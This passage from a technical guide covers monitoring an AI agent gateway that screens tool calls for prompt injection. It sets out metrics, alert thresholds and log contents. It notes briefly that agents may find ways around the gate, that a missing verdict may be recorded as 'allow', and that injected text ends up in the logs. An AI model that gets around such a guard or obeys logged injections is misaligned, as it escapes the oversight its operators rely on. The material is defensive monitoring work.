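| Share of dispatched calls that the guard model clears | The first pass is flagging more harmless text, or the guard model has become too lenient | More real attacks, or a guard prompt that has become too strict |
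| Denials that people overturn | The guard model is too strict, or people are approving without reading | Better verdicts, or users who have stopped appealing |
| Timeouts | An overload, an outage or a deliberate flood | Spare capacity, or software that records a missing verdict as "allow" |
| 99th percentile of delay | Queues or very long inputs if the median is steady; a slower model or a broken prompt cache if both rise | Shorter inputs, or reviews that the gateway is skipping |
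| Tasks completed | Fewer false denials, or agents that have found a way around the gate | False denials, or an agent that gives up after one |

The gateway should break each signal down by tool, source of text and software version, because no single signal identifies the cause. If the dispatch rate doubles for one tool on the day its supplier changes the output format, the new format is the likely cause.

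Alerts have to allow for random variation. If the gateway normally dispatches 10 percent of 1,000 calls an hour, the count will fall between about 72 and 128 in nearly every hour. Real traffic comes in bursts, so the team should widen that range using its own traffic history. Some events justify an alert the first time they happen, such as an irreversible call that ran without a verdict or a known test injection that got through.

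Each log entry should include the versions of the detector, guard model and prompt, the thresholds in force, the score, the verdict, and what ran. Without the versions, an auditor can't tell whether a change in the denial rate came from the traffic or from an update. The logs will contain injected text and private messages, so access needs to be restricted. An agent that summarises them will read every injection the gate has caught, so its tool calls need checking too.
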